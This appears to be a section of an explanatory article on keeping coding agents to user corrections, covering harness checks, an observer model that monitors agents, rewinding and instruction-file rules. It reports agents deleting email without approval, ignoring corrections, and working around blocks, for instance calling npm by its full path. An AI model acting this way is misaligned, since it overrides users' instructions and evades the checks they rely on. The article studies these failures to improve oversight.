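
How far a program can check a correction depends on what the user asked for. The examples below are illustrative and don't come from a study.

| Correction | What a program could do | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| "Use pnpm, not npm" | Refuse commands that run npm | A call that uses npm's full path |
| "Don't touch the payment page" | Refuse edits to that page's files | A change to a shared button that appears on the page |
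| "Don't go back to the old release" | Reject a lockfile that lists it | Another release with the same security hole |
| "Don't delete anything until I tell you to" | Require the user's approval for each deletion | Email that the agent archives instead |
| "Write shorter comments" | Limit the length of comments | Short comments that explain nothing |
| "The calendar looks too busy" | Nothing reliable | Almost everything |

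The email rule is a good candidate for enforcement by the harness because deletions are easy to recognise and hard to reverse. If the harness in Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment had required the user's approval for every deletion, it would have prevented the unapproved deletions in all 30 sessions where they occurred.

Corrections about taste and design intent are hard to check automatically. A program can count the colours in a calendar, but it can't check whether the developer will find the page calm, or whether the agent has followed instructions like "keep this simple" or "make it feel like the rest of the site". For these corrections, the user has to look at the result or give the agent an example to copy.

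A language model can judge some of the cases in between. Microsoft's rules for the VS Code editor forbid one component to use another's stored settings directly, and recognising a violation requires knowing which settings belong to which component. For rules like this, ContextCov uses a model to judge the code and issues only a warning, because the model may be wrong. Such checks made up 93 of its 788. The share would probably be higher among corrections that users type, because Sharma's rules came from documentation and from settings for automatic tools.

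### Stepping in when an agent is stuck

Hooks catch actions that somebody foresaw, but loops are harder to describe in advance because each step may be reasonable on its own. *Wink* handles loops with a second model that reads the agent's work while the agent keeps working. The harness calls this observer at regular intervals, every five steps in one test. The observer receives the user's messages and the agent's reasoning, actions and results, and decides whether the agent has departed from its instructions, got stuck or misused a tool.

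The agent keeps working while the observer runs. After each action, the harness checks whether the observer has finished. If the observer has found a problem, the harness adds a short list of things to do and avoid to the agent's context. The user doesn't see this message. In one case, a developer had asked for a particular review tool in its "thorough" mode, but the agent began collecting the changes by hand. The observer's message named the right tool and mode, and the agent then used them.

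A third model judged whether the agent had recovered within its next 15 steps.

| Problem | Recovered, conversations with one intervention | Recovered, conversations with several |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | 94.3% | 73.8% |
| Failed tool calls | 91.6% | 87.9% |
| Departure from instructions | 87.8% | 78.5% |
| All | 90.9% | 79.1% |

Loops had the best recovery rate after one message, but the worst when the agent needed more than one. An agent that is still looping after a clear message probably has a problem that advice can't fix, such as a hard merge conflict.

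These rates overstate how much stepping in helps. A manual check of some of the judgments found that about 86% of the recoveries were real. Some agents would also have recovered without help, and the team noticed cases where the message arrived after the agent had already recovered.

Two comparisons in the same work allow for this. In one, the team ran the observer on two groups of conversations but sent its messages to only one group. The observer found a problem in 15.1% of its checks with messages and 18.6% without, a reduction of about a fifth. The other was a 15-day trial that split live use in half. With the system on, developers stepped in 4.2% less often per session and agents used 5.3% fewer tokens. The benefit is therefore better described as real but modest than as 90.9%.

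When the agent did not recover, the most common reason (37% of those conversations) was that it ignored the message. The guidance is text in the context, so it can fail in the same way as the user's correction. It also comes after the mistake. In the pnpm session, the observer might notice the npm install a few steps later, in time for the agent to remove the extra lockfile, but an agent can't undo an email it has sent to the wrong people.

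### Correcting in place, rewinding or starting again

When a mistake comes back, the user can object in the same conversation, return to a point before the mistake and continue from there, or open a new session.

| What the user does | What leaves the context | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects in place | Nothing | Nothing, but the mistake stays as an example |
| Rewinds | The mistake, the objection and everything after them | Later decisions, and the record of the refusal |
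| Starts a new session | Everything except the standing instructions | All decisions and corrections made only in chat |

No published experiment appears to compare the three approaches after a user's correction, so the choice rests on indirect evidence. Correcting in place is probably enough for an isolated slip. Most of the install commands in the pnpm session are correct, so the agent has good examples to imitate. All the recoveries in *Wink* happened without removing anything.

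Rewinding makes more sense when the agent keeps building on a bad start, as in Huang and colleagues' t-SNE example. But it also deletes the user's objection. In the library example, which uses invented numbers, going back to before the refusal restores the 60% chance that the agent proposes the old release. So the developer has to add the lesson, for example "don't use the old release, it has a security hole", to the message they resume from.

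Depending on the harness, going back in the conversation may also fail to undo changes that commands made on disk. The extra lockfile could remain after every mention of npm is gone from the conversation, and the agent would then find evidence for the wrong tool with no explanation of how it got there.

Starting a new session is the most thorough way to remove old attempts from the agent's context, but it also removes the most information. The agent can reread the code on disk, though files rarely record why the user rejected something.

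So before starting again, it is worth putting each correction and its reason in the opening message or an instruction file. For the library conflict, this could be a line with the old release, the security hole and the two fixes that have already failed.

### Turning reviewers' corrections into rules

*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* describes a Microsoft team's routine for turning corrections into rules. The agent writes code and goes through a checklist, and then a person reviews the result. If the author accepts a review comment, they ask whether the mistake could plausibly occur in a different context. If it could, which rules out typing errors, it becomes a rule in a shared instruction file that every agent the team uses loads in its next session.

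Each rule also comes with some background. For example, one rule required developers to add any new internal connection to an approved list, and its entry recorded where the rule applied, why the team wanted it, and which review comment had prompted it. This background makes it easier to tell later whether the rule is still needed.

In four weeks, the file grew from 5 general rules to 18, with more than 15 coding standards and a 15-item checklist. The paper says that all of them came from review feedback, but its breakdown of the 18 rules attributes seven to human reviewers, four to automatic review tools, four to the agents' own analysis and three to failures in live systems.

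The main evidence is the absence of repeats described earlier, but a true repeat rate of about 4% would be compatible with that result even if all 74 "session-exposures" had given the agent a real chance to repeat an error.

The team also reports that reviewers now spend less time on small errors and more on design. In a sample of 36 proposed changes, 14% of review comments concerned mechanical errors or style. But the paper gives no figures from before the rules, so it's unclear whether the share fell.

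The method is sensible, takes little effort, and would suit the pnpm correction well. To add the missing comparison group, the paper proposes a trial that gives similar tasks to agents with and without the rules. It also proposes a benchmark in which early tasks produce corrections and later tasks test whether those corrections last. This would measure repeated mistakes much more directly than any of the studies above.

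### What the remedies cost

Each added rule gives the agent more text to read. The Microsoft team's instructions reached about 4,800 words after four weeks, less than 5% of a 128,000-token context window. McMillan found that file length had no clear effect up to 500 lines, so length alone may not be the main problem. Poorly scoped rules may matter more. One programmer told Ma and colleagues that when the file became "too bloated", the agent began applying rules where they didn't belong.

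Rules can also contradict each other. One of the Microsoft team's rules required agents to close every resource of a certain type after use, but a later rule required connections from a shared pool, which are of that type, to stay open. The process had no automatic check that would have caught the conflict, but a reviewer noticed it and the team narrowed the first rule.

A mistaken check that blocks actions can be more disruptive than a mistaken sentence in a file. ContextCov interprets unclear rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" also blocks yarn and bun, two other package managers, everywhere in the project. Sharma defends this, arguing that a developer can correct a false block, whereas a missed violation may go unnoticed. That is reasonable for a supervised agent, but an unsupervised agent working overnight could spend hours trying to get past a rule that nobody meant to apply.

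Tasks with ContextCov's checks also took about a minute and a half longer on average than tasks with the file alone, an increase of 29%. On pylint, the project with the most checks (135), the agent solved none of the six tasks, compared with three when it had only the file. Six tasks are too few to show that the checks caused the drop, and on Django's 114 tasks the agent solved nine more with the checks.

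Developers also have to maintain these rules and hooks. Those whom Ma and colleagues interviewed said they tended to add rules and rarely revised old ones. The Microsoft team's method also tends to accumulate rules, since it refines them but seldom removes them. An outdated instruction can mislead an agent, as happened when Codex CLI rewrote working code to match an old instruction file. An outdated hook is harder to work around. If the website later moves from pnpm to another package manager, the hook will keep blocking the right command until the developer remembers to change it.
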